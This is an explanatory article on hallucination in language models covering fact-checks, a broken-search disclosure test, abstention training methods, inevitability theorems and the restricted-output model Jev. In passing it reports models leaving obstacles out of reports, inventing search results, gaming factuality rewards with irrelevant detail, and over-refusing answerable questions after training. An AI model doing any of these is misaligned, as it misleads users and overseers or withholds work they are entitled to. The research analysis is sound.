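Checks also remove correct statements. Suppose two of the 20 claims are false, and the check removes 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. On average it removes 1.6 false claims and 0.9 true ones, which raises the share of correct claims from 90% to about 98%. That improvement usually justifies losing some true claims. If drafts of this length averaged only 0.2 false claims, the same check would remove about six true claims for every false one.

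Built-in checks don't always prevent hallucinations, as the legal tools show. LexisNexis advertised at least five "crucial checkpoints" for every prompt, but its tool still hallucinated on about one question in six. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw's database marks as no longer good law. If so, the check removes the citation but leaves the false claim in place, and readers lose the easiest way to discover the error.

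### When the search tool fails

A model that relies on search also needs to disclose when it could not search, and OpenAI's broken-search-tool test checks whether it does. In late September 2026, OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test for the two smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. These ratios are not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's tenfold advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the original version.

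The test measures whether a model discloses that search was unavailable, not whether its answer is correct. A model fails if it answers correctly from memory without mentioning the missing search, or if it invents search results, which misleads the user far more. An unavailable tool is also easy to recognise. A search that works but returns an old page produces no error message, and this test does not show whether the model would warn the user that the page is old.

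The improvement may not carry over to the two GPT-6.2 models. Mowshowitz noted that they are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

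## Can a model be trained to say when it does not know?

Even with search, a model will get questions it can't answer, and must abstain or guess. Post-training usually favours guessing, so researchers have tried changing its example answers and rewards.

### Examples built from the model's own failures

Writing good examples of abstention requires knowing which questions the model can already answer, so the early methods tested the model first. Training it to respond "I don't know" to a question it can answer teaches it to withhold knowledge, while training it on the correct answer to a question it can't answer teaches it to claim knowledge it lacks.

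In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once. They added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model had answered correctly, and "I am unsure" if it had not. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model answers a new question and then completes a sentence that begins "I am".

R-Tuning was tested on three LLaMA-type models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the models refused 87% to 99% of the time after R-Tuning, and at most 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the result doesn't show whether the R-Tuned models still answered what they knew. R-Tuning also keeps the correct answer in the "unsure" examples, so it trains the model on facts it did not know. Gekhman and colleagues later found that such facts do harm once a model has learned them, though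 R-Tuning limits the risk by making only one pass through the data.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from Llama 2 Chat 13B to see how often the model got each question right. They used the results to build training examples in several ways. The simplest kept a correct answer if at least one of the ten was right, and otherwise substituted an apology for not knowing. Another began each kept answer with a phrase that matched how often the model was right, such as "I'm absolutely certain that". A third turned all ten answers into training examples and replaced only the wrong ones with the apology, so a question the model usually got right produced many answers and few apologies.

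The table shows how often each version declined to answer. "Missed" questions are those the model did not get right either before or after training. The model could not have learned the answers to the questions about papers from 2023.

| Method | Missed trivia questions | Trivia questions it used to get right | Papers from 2023 | Familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no training | 34% | 13% | 29% | 2% |
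| Answer or apology | 48% | 10% | 34% | 8% |
| Confidence in words | 59% | 11% | 80% | 4% |
| All ten answers | 68% | 16% | 86% | 9% |

The answer-or-apology version still answered two-thirds of the questions about new papers, perhaps partly because its rule counts a question as known even if the model answers it correctly only one time in ten. The versions that accounted for how often the model answered each question correctly were much better at declining the impossible questions.

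### Labels that go out of date

All of these examples record what the model could answer before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes that. In a trial run for *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on only the questions it already answered correctly and with the most certainty. Among the exam questions where the model had initially given the correct option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%.

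If the model improves enough to answer a question it used to get wrong, an "I don't know" label teaches it to decline a question it can now answer. Labels can also conflict from the start, because two very similar questions get opposite labels if the model happens to answer one correctly and the other incorrectly.

Zhu and colleagues remove the "I don't know" examples whose correct answers became more likely in the trial run. They then keep only the remaining examples where the model is least certain. This makes the labels less outdated, but they are still set before the main training begins.

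### Three-way rewards

Reinforcement learning can do without fixed labels, because it scores the answers the model gives at that point in training. A three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and some value a for an abstention. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so answering beats abstaining only if p is greater than (1 + a)/2. With a = 0 this threshold is 50%, the same as on a test with an error penalty of 1.

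*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group of eight contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is (2 − 5)/8, or about −0.38, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With five right and two wrong, the average is about +0.38, and the abstention becomes less likely. Training therefore encourages abstention only on questions where wrong answers outnumber right ones, and stops encouraging it if the model improves enough to reverse that balance. A reward that gives −1 for anything but a correct answer cannot do this, because it treats an abstention as an error.

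They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used other language models as graders. These results are for Llama on CRAG when it also received retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
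| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Per 100 questions, the model trained with the three-way reward gave about 4 fewer right answers and made 20 fewer errors than the one trained with the two-way reward. It also got more questions right than before training, so only part of the drop in errors came from abstaining. On questions that ask for a comparison, such as which of two things is larger, errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the improvement came from additional correct answers.

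Wei and colleagues also tried adding fixed labels. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, gave the model the full reward for abstaining. Llama's average net score over four tests with documents fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to labels that no longer matched what the model knew.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

The next table shows how the value of an abstention affected Llama's results on CRAG. The share of right answers is calculated from the other figures.

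| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if p exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 lost about 1 right answer per 100 questions and avoided 7.5 errors. Raising it again to 0.5 lost 6 more right answers and avoided fewer than 4 more errors. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 gives the best balance, but they compare the settings with a score that also counts an abstention as 0. The best reward depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user. If it is worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2.

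Smaller models can respond much more abruptly to this training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages right, wrong and abstained.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if p exceeds | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
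|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Average scores explain the extremes. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and scores −0.5 on average, so when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, abstaining was never better than guessing, and both models stopped doing it. Without the "I don't know" option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, which averages about −0.06 per question. Once the reward for abstaining reached 0, Granite could therefore score higher by answering "I don't know" to everything. Qwen got 67.5% right, which averages 0.35 per question and is better than always abstaining, even at a reward of 0.3.

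Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy, but their results for Qwen are less encouraging. At a reward of 0, it gave about ten fewer right answers per 100 questions than the untrained model with the same five options, and about the same number of wrong ones. At 0.3, it gave 17 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but these losses of right answers are larger.

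### Rewarding accurate confidence

A three-way reward builds one threshold into the model. The alternative is to train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right, and let the user or developer decide what is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, and gives a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

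c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts and other predictions. If the answer has probability p of being right, the model earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise. The expected reward is therefore

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is never negative, so for any answer the model earns most by setting q equal to p. It then earns p², which grows with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 if the model states 70%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. Another answer with a 20% chance earns at most 0.04.

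Other ways of grading confidence can reward deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, right or wrong. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn more, at 0. A reward for calibration alone has the same weakness.

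Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed to answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

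| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On other subjects, the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average, which is better than the alternatives but too much for a fixed threshold to be reliable. Its confidence ratings still separated correct answers from incorrect ones about as well on other subjects (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69). A developer moving to a new subject could therefore keep the ratings but would need to choose a new threshold.

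Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the prompt reduced the error of the model trained only for correctness from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis.

### Long answers

In a long answer, the choice is usually which claims to include, not whether to answer. Tian and colleagues (2023) and the FLAME method (2024) used automatic fact-checkers to build pairs of better and worse answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO). More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false claims, so a model trained on these pairs may simply learn to write less.

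Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, countered this in their own preference training by using only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, checked them with VeriScore, and picked the eligible pair with the largest gap in precision.

Their main method uses reinforcement learning, where the model can find further shortcuts. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but mostly irrelevant. Their final reward therefore has three parts:

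F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those claims that the checker supports. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights given to detail and overall quality.

Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all supported, and another makes 50, of which 40 are supported. The first part of the reward is 0.83 for the short answer and 0.78 for the long one. If λ is 0.1, the second part adds 0.18 to the short answer and 0.37 to the long one, so the long answer has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.01. The logarithm makes each additional fact add less, which limits the reward for piling up trivia. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that includes a score for general quality and a penalty for answers that are too long or repetitive.

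Across six tests of long answers, the model trained by Chen and colleagues had a hallucination rate (the share of claims that failed the check) 23.1 percentage points lower than before training, and it gave 23% more supported facts. A language model judged its answers at least as helpful overall. Chen and colleagues used a faster version of VeriScore in training and the original for the final evaluation. But the two versions work in much the same way, so training could have rewarded a kind of false claim that VeriScore tends to accept, and the evaluation could have missed it.

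Training a model to leave out doubtful claims differs from teaching it to say "I don't know". A biography that omits a doubtful date is more accurate, but the reader can't tell whether the model lacked the date or left it out as unimportant.

### Right answers lost for errors avoided

Every method that teaches a model to abstain also makes it withhold some correct answers. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples cut correct answers on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how many errors the training prevents.

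Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After training, it declines to answer 6 of the questions it would have got right and 24 of those it would have got wrong. It now has 54 right and 16 wrong, so its score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones, rises from 20 to 38. It has lost one right answer for every four errors avoided. If a right answer earns one point, this is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.25 points.

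On easier questions, the same model might get 90 right and 10 wrong. If it declines the same proportions of each as before, it loses 9 right answers to avoid 6 errors, and its net score falls from 80 to 77. The training is then worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than 1.5 points.

The next table applies this calculation to the published results, using changes per 100 questions. The factual tests are the four in *TruthRL*, run without documents.

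| Model and training | Test | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | Factual | 1.1 | 32.6 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way reward | Factual | 4.1 | 48.5 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning | Factual | 12.9 | 50.1 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | Factual | 12.2 | 19.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B, abstention reward of 0.3 | Medical exams | 17.4 | 17.0 | 1.02 |

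The results in the first two rows are impressive, but before this training the models were wrong on more than half of these questions, so there were many errors to remove. A current model that makes far fewer errors would have less to gain from the same training and could lose more.

### New subjects and learned phrases

Training on one kind of question can also make a model decline questions of another kind that it could answer. In *Alignment for Honesty*, the version that used all ten answers declined 16% of the trivia questions the model had previously got right, but 24% of such questions from a set based on Google searches.

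*TruthRL* reports the most extreme case, in which a model trained with R-Tuning on factual questions was tested on school maths. It abstained on 91.3% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly, down from 83.0% before training. Over-refusal may not be the only cause, because fine-tuning on correct answers alone also cut the score, to 16.3%. Training on short factual answers seems to have damaged the model's maths, so many of the problems it declined may have been ones it could no longer solve. Training with the three-way reward instead raised the score slightly, to 84.6%, and the model abstained on only 2.7% of the problems.

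A model can also learn to say "I don't know" now and then, with little connection to what it knows. One sign is that it abstains more often but the answers it still gives are no more reliable. Jha and colleagues produced this effect by replacing a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. At an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite then abstained on 21% of the medical questions, three times as often as with reinforcement learning alone. But 49% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 50% without the random examples.

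The contrast was sharper at a reward of 0. Granite abstained on about three-quarters of the questions with or without the random examples, but when it did answer, it was right 71% of the time without them and 48% with them. Each percentage is based on fewer than 30 answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

They added the random examples because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally, and the untrained Granite almost never abstained on a set of hard maths problems. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on those problems from 46% to 66% but left its abstention rate at zero. Some supervised examples may be necessary to get the model to start abstaining, but they need to reflect what it knows.

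A model may also learn to abstain only when the prompt tells it to. Jha and colleagues told their models in every prompt to answer only if certain. A model trained this way may go back to guessing when a user types only the question.

### Developers' use of abstention training

Some of this research comes from companies that build assistants. Meta researchers worked on both *TruthRL* and *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and the code for both is public. *TruthRL* appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2026, and Chen and colleagues published a revision of their paper that July. A company that publishes a method may not use it to train its products.

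The behaviour of released models does not show whether they were trained with a three-way reward either. Such a reward could explain why Gemini 4 Carbon so rarely guesses on AA-Omniscience, but so could supervised examples or a separate check on the model's confidence. OpenAI's Model Spec is no more specific. It ranks right answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, which fits any abstention reward between −1 for an error and 1 for a right answer.

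## Can hallucination be eliminated?

People who call hallucination inevitable may mean that any model forced to answer every question will get some wrong, that any useful model will get some wrong, or that current models can't make fewer errors than they do. Researchers have proved the first claim. The second depends on what the model has to be useful for, and no theorem shows that current error rates are unavoidable.

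### Correct answers chosen to defeat the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved the claim about forced answers for every model a computer can run. They imagine a world where each question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s), which some program can compute. A model trains on questions paired with their correct answers. It counts as hallucinating if, however long it trains, it still answers at least one question incorrectly.

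This definition is much broader than the usual one. A model counts as hallucinating if it answers even one of infinitely many questions wrongly, and the wrong answer doesn't have to be plausible. Taken literally, the definition even counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f(s) is something else.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century:

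1. List the models, treating each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
2. List all possible questions, and enter every model's answer to every question in a table.
3. Read down the diagonal, taking model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2, and so on.
4. Choose correct answers that differ from every answer on the diagonal.

Here is a small example with made-up answers, where bold marks the diagonal.

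| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 4 | yes | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes | yes |

Each model gets at least one question wrong, the one with its own number. More training doesn't help, because every stage of training already has its own row. Changing the model's design or prompts doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues extend the argument to any computable model by applying it to a list of only that model's own training stages. The correct answers used to show that the model errs may then differ from those used for another model.

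The argument's weakness is that it chooses the correct answers after the models are fixed, like an exam whose answer key is written after the students hand in their papers. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, the three researchers said that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". But the proof shows only that the model would fail to match some computable set of correct answers, not that anyone would ever ask the questions it gets wrong.

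They do give more natural examples, based on the limited amount of computation that current models can do for a question of a given length. One task is to list every string of n letters that uses only A and B. There are 1,024 such strings for n = 10 but more than 10³⁰ for n = 100, so no current model could finish the longer list. But a model that explained this and stopped would not be hallucinating in the ordinary sense.

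Xu and colleagues also say that their main theorem does not apply to a model with outside knowledge, such as a database, because the model gets information about f that was not in its training examples. This exception is limited. A calculator can compute any sum within its range, but a finite database can answer only finitely many questions, and the same construction works on the rest.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

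A second theorem in the paper uses an invented world in which the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of every model listed up to that point. Model 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and every later question, so it is nearly always wrong in that world. The same model could be right about everything in another world, so the theorem implies nothing about error rates in the real one.

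A model can make infinitely many errors and still rarely be wrong. For example, a model that is wrong only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes just six errors in the first million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of an error can become negligible even though infinitely many inputs still produce one.

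People ask some questions far more often than others. Even if the number of possible questions is unlimited, a finite set accounts for 99.9% of what people ask. A model that had learned the answers to that set would be wrong at most 0.1% of the time. The set could be too large to learn in practice, and the lower bound for base models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* shows how much error gaps in the training text can cause. But that bound does not determine the error rate of a finished assistant. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong more than four times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon.

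### Learning what is valid from examples

Xu and colleagues' model has to answer every question it gets. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a model that can choose what to write, in a framework called language generation in the limit. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes this framework as a game between an algorithm and an adversary.

The game starts with an infinite list of candidate languages, where a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as the set of all true statements. The adversary secretly picks one language, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string in K eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm produces a string of its own and is not told whether that string is in K. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is in K and has not already appeared.

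E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had earlier studied the harder task of identifying K exactly, which is impossible for many lists of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every such list. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) points out that their result requires no assumptions about probabilities or how the algorithm is built.

An example with numbers shows why generation is easier. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. The numbers in K stand for true statements, and the missing number, if there is one, stands for a falsehood. The algorithm always produces the number after the largest it has seen. If 17 is missing, the algorithm will wrongly produce it when 16 is the largest number so far, but it can't do so once it has seen a number above 17.

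Identification is impossible in this example because the adversary can keep changing which number it holds back. Suppose it first holds back 17. If the algorithm never guesses "everything except 17", the adversary holds back 17 forever, and the algorithm never identifies K. If the algorithm does make that guess, the adversary reveals 17 and holds back a larger number. If this goes on forever, every number eventually appears, so K is the set of all numbers, but the algorithm keeps making guesses that leave one out.

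### What an error-free generator leaves out

Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas asked in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) whether an algorithm can avoid errors and also have breadth, which roughly means being able to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had noticed that their own algorithm starts with breadth but makes errors, then loses breadth as it learns to produce only valid strings.

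In the number example, no algorithm can have both for every possible K. Suppose that from some point on, an algorithm could produce every unseen number in K and nothing else. Those numbers and the ones it had already seen would together be exactly K, so it would have identified K, which is impossible.

But the loss can be small. An algorithm that is allowed to produce any number above the largest it has seen will eventually stop making errors, and at any point it leaves out only finitely many valid numbers. It avoids 17 until 17 appears, because it can't determine whether 17 is invalid or just hasn't appeared yet. A model has a similar problem with an obscure fact missing from its pretraining text.

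If someone told the algorithm that 17 was the missing number, it could safely produce all the others. Pretraining text has no such labels, but post-training can mark particular statements as wrong. A limit on what a model can learn from valid examples alone therefore does not necessarily apply to an assistant that has been through post-training.

For some collections of languages, the trade-off is harder to avoid. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) lets the algorithm keep making errors at a certain rate and measures its breadth by density, roughly how much of the language it covers. For every combination of density and error rate, there is a collection for which an algorithm can achieve that combination but no stricter one. The paper leaves open when an algorithm can gain breadth by making more errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) also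 allows infinitely many errors, and lets the adversary permanently omit part of the language, as real training text does.

These results concern what an algorithm can eventually achieve, usually with no limit on computing power, and they cover generators that choose their own output. An assistant has to respond to the user's question, so if it avoids errors by leaving things out, it will often decline to answer.

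### Can abstention eliminate errors?

OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since models can't determine the answers to some real questions. Kalai and colleagues' simple program supports OpenAI's point about abstaining. It abstains on everything it can't look up or calculate, so it never hallucinates, but it is still useful to anyone whose question it covers. The claim that every useful model must sometimes be wrong is therefore false unless "useful" means able to answer a much wider range of questions.

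The option to abstain does less to show that hallucination can be eliminated in a general assistant. A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it is useless. A calibrated model that answers only when its confidence is above 90% may still get up to one answer in ten wrong. If its confidence is spread evenly between 90% and 100%, about 5% of its answers will be wrong.

A higher threshold reduces errors but also makes the model withhold more correct answers, a loss that studies of abstention training have measured. Only a threshold of 100% would guarantee that a calibrated model made no errors. But a language model's final calculation gives every possible token a probability above zero, so its computed confidence in an answer never reaches 100%, and a model with that threshold would never answer. Real models are also imperfectly calibrated, and they repeat some errors with high confidence.

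Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines what even an ideal system could achieve by abstaining. He counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination and asks how many questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly. His example is a formal mathematical theory that can prove some statements, disprove others, and do neither for the rest. If the theory is rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on the rest.

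The same obstacle is easier to see with computer programs. Suppose a checker predicts what a program will print when given its own code as input. The checker must be right whenever the program prints "yes" or "no", but may abstain if the program does neither. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the code it receives, and prints "no" if the checker predicts "yes", or "yes" if the checker predicts "no" or abstains. When this program receives its own code, the checker either makes a wrong prediction or abstains where it had to answer.

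A program can still be useful within these limits. It could search for a proof and a disproof of a statement at the same time, and abstain if it found neither within an hour. It would never wrongly report that a statement was provable or disprovable. A longer time limit would let it settle more statements, though no fixed limit would let it settle them all.

The obstacle is also absent from some simpler theories. In Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, a program can in principle settle every statement. Xu and colleagues still list it among the problems on which language models are prone to hallucinate, because the computation needed grows extremely fast with the length of the statement. Imamura stresses that his theorem concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate. The theorem is also of little help with questions about people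 or history, which a program can't answer by searching for a proof.

### Jev, a model that only picks answers

Another way to prevent invented text is to build a model that doesn't write. TypeSafe AI released such a model, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026. The company's founder, Diogo Almeida, claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev "can't" hallucinate.

Software sends Jev data and questions whose possible answers the developer has defined in advance. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes the main types of question: a Choice picks from named options, a Score rates the data against a rubric, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can’t hallucinate* reports a limit of 255 options and objects that the claim that Jev can't hallucinate rests on restricting its answers rather than on a technical breakthrough.

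The restriction prevents Jev from inventing a court case, because it can return only what the developer has put on the list. But it can still choose wrongly. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, a company gives Jev a customer's message and recent transactions and asks whether the customer is requesting a refund. If the customer wrote "I don't want a refund, I want it repaired" and Jev gave "yes" a probability of 95%, the answer would be false even though Jev had invented no text. Under Imamura's definition, a definite "yes" here would be a hallucination. Tom's Hardware notes that Jev can misclassify information or respond to the literal wording of a question instead of its meaning.

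The list of options can also cause errors. The follow-up question in the same example offers "refund", "store credit" and "unclear". If the developer had left out "unclear", software that acted on the most likely option would have to choose a wrong answer for the customer who wants a repair.

Jev's probabilities are meant to help software decide when to act and when to involve a person. TypeSafe aims for them to be well calibrated, but even with perfect calibration, one in five answers with a probability of 80% would be wrong. Four days after Jev's release, paddo (2026) objected in *The Thirty-Cent Judge* that TypeSafe had not published a calibration curve and that its launch tests measured agreement with GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 rather than correctness. Agreement is weaker evidence because two models can make the same mistake.

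A model with restricted output can still make errors, as results from the recruitment company Jack & Jill show. The company uses Jev to reduce 6,000 candidates for a job to 2,000 before a second model looks at them more closely. TypeSafe reported that, in an offline test on 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists left out 5.4% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a conventional language model, left out 6.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

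Jev can be more reliable if software ignores its less certain answers. According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, an engineer tested it on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the text that AI agents read. Jev was at least 90% certain on 41.1% of the cases (about 454), and all of those answers were correct. With that number of cases, the true error rate on similar ones could still be as high as about 0.7%. A person or another model would have to handle the other 651 or so cases, and could also get them wrong.
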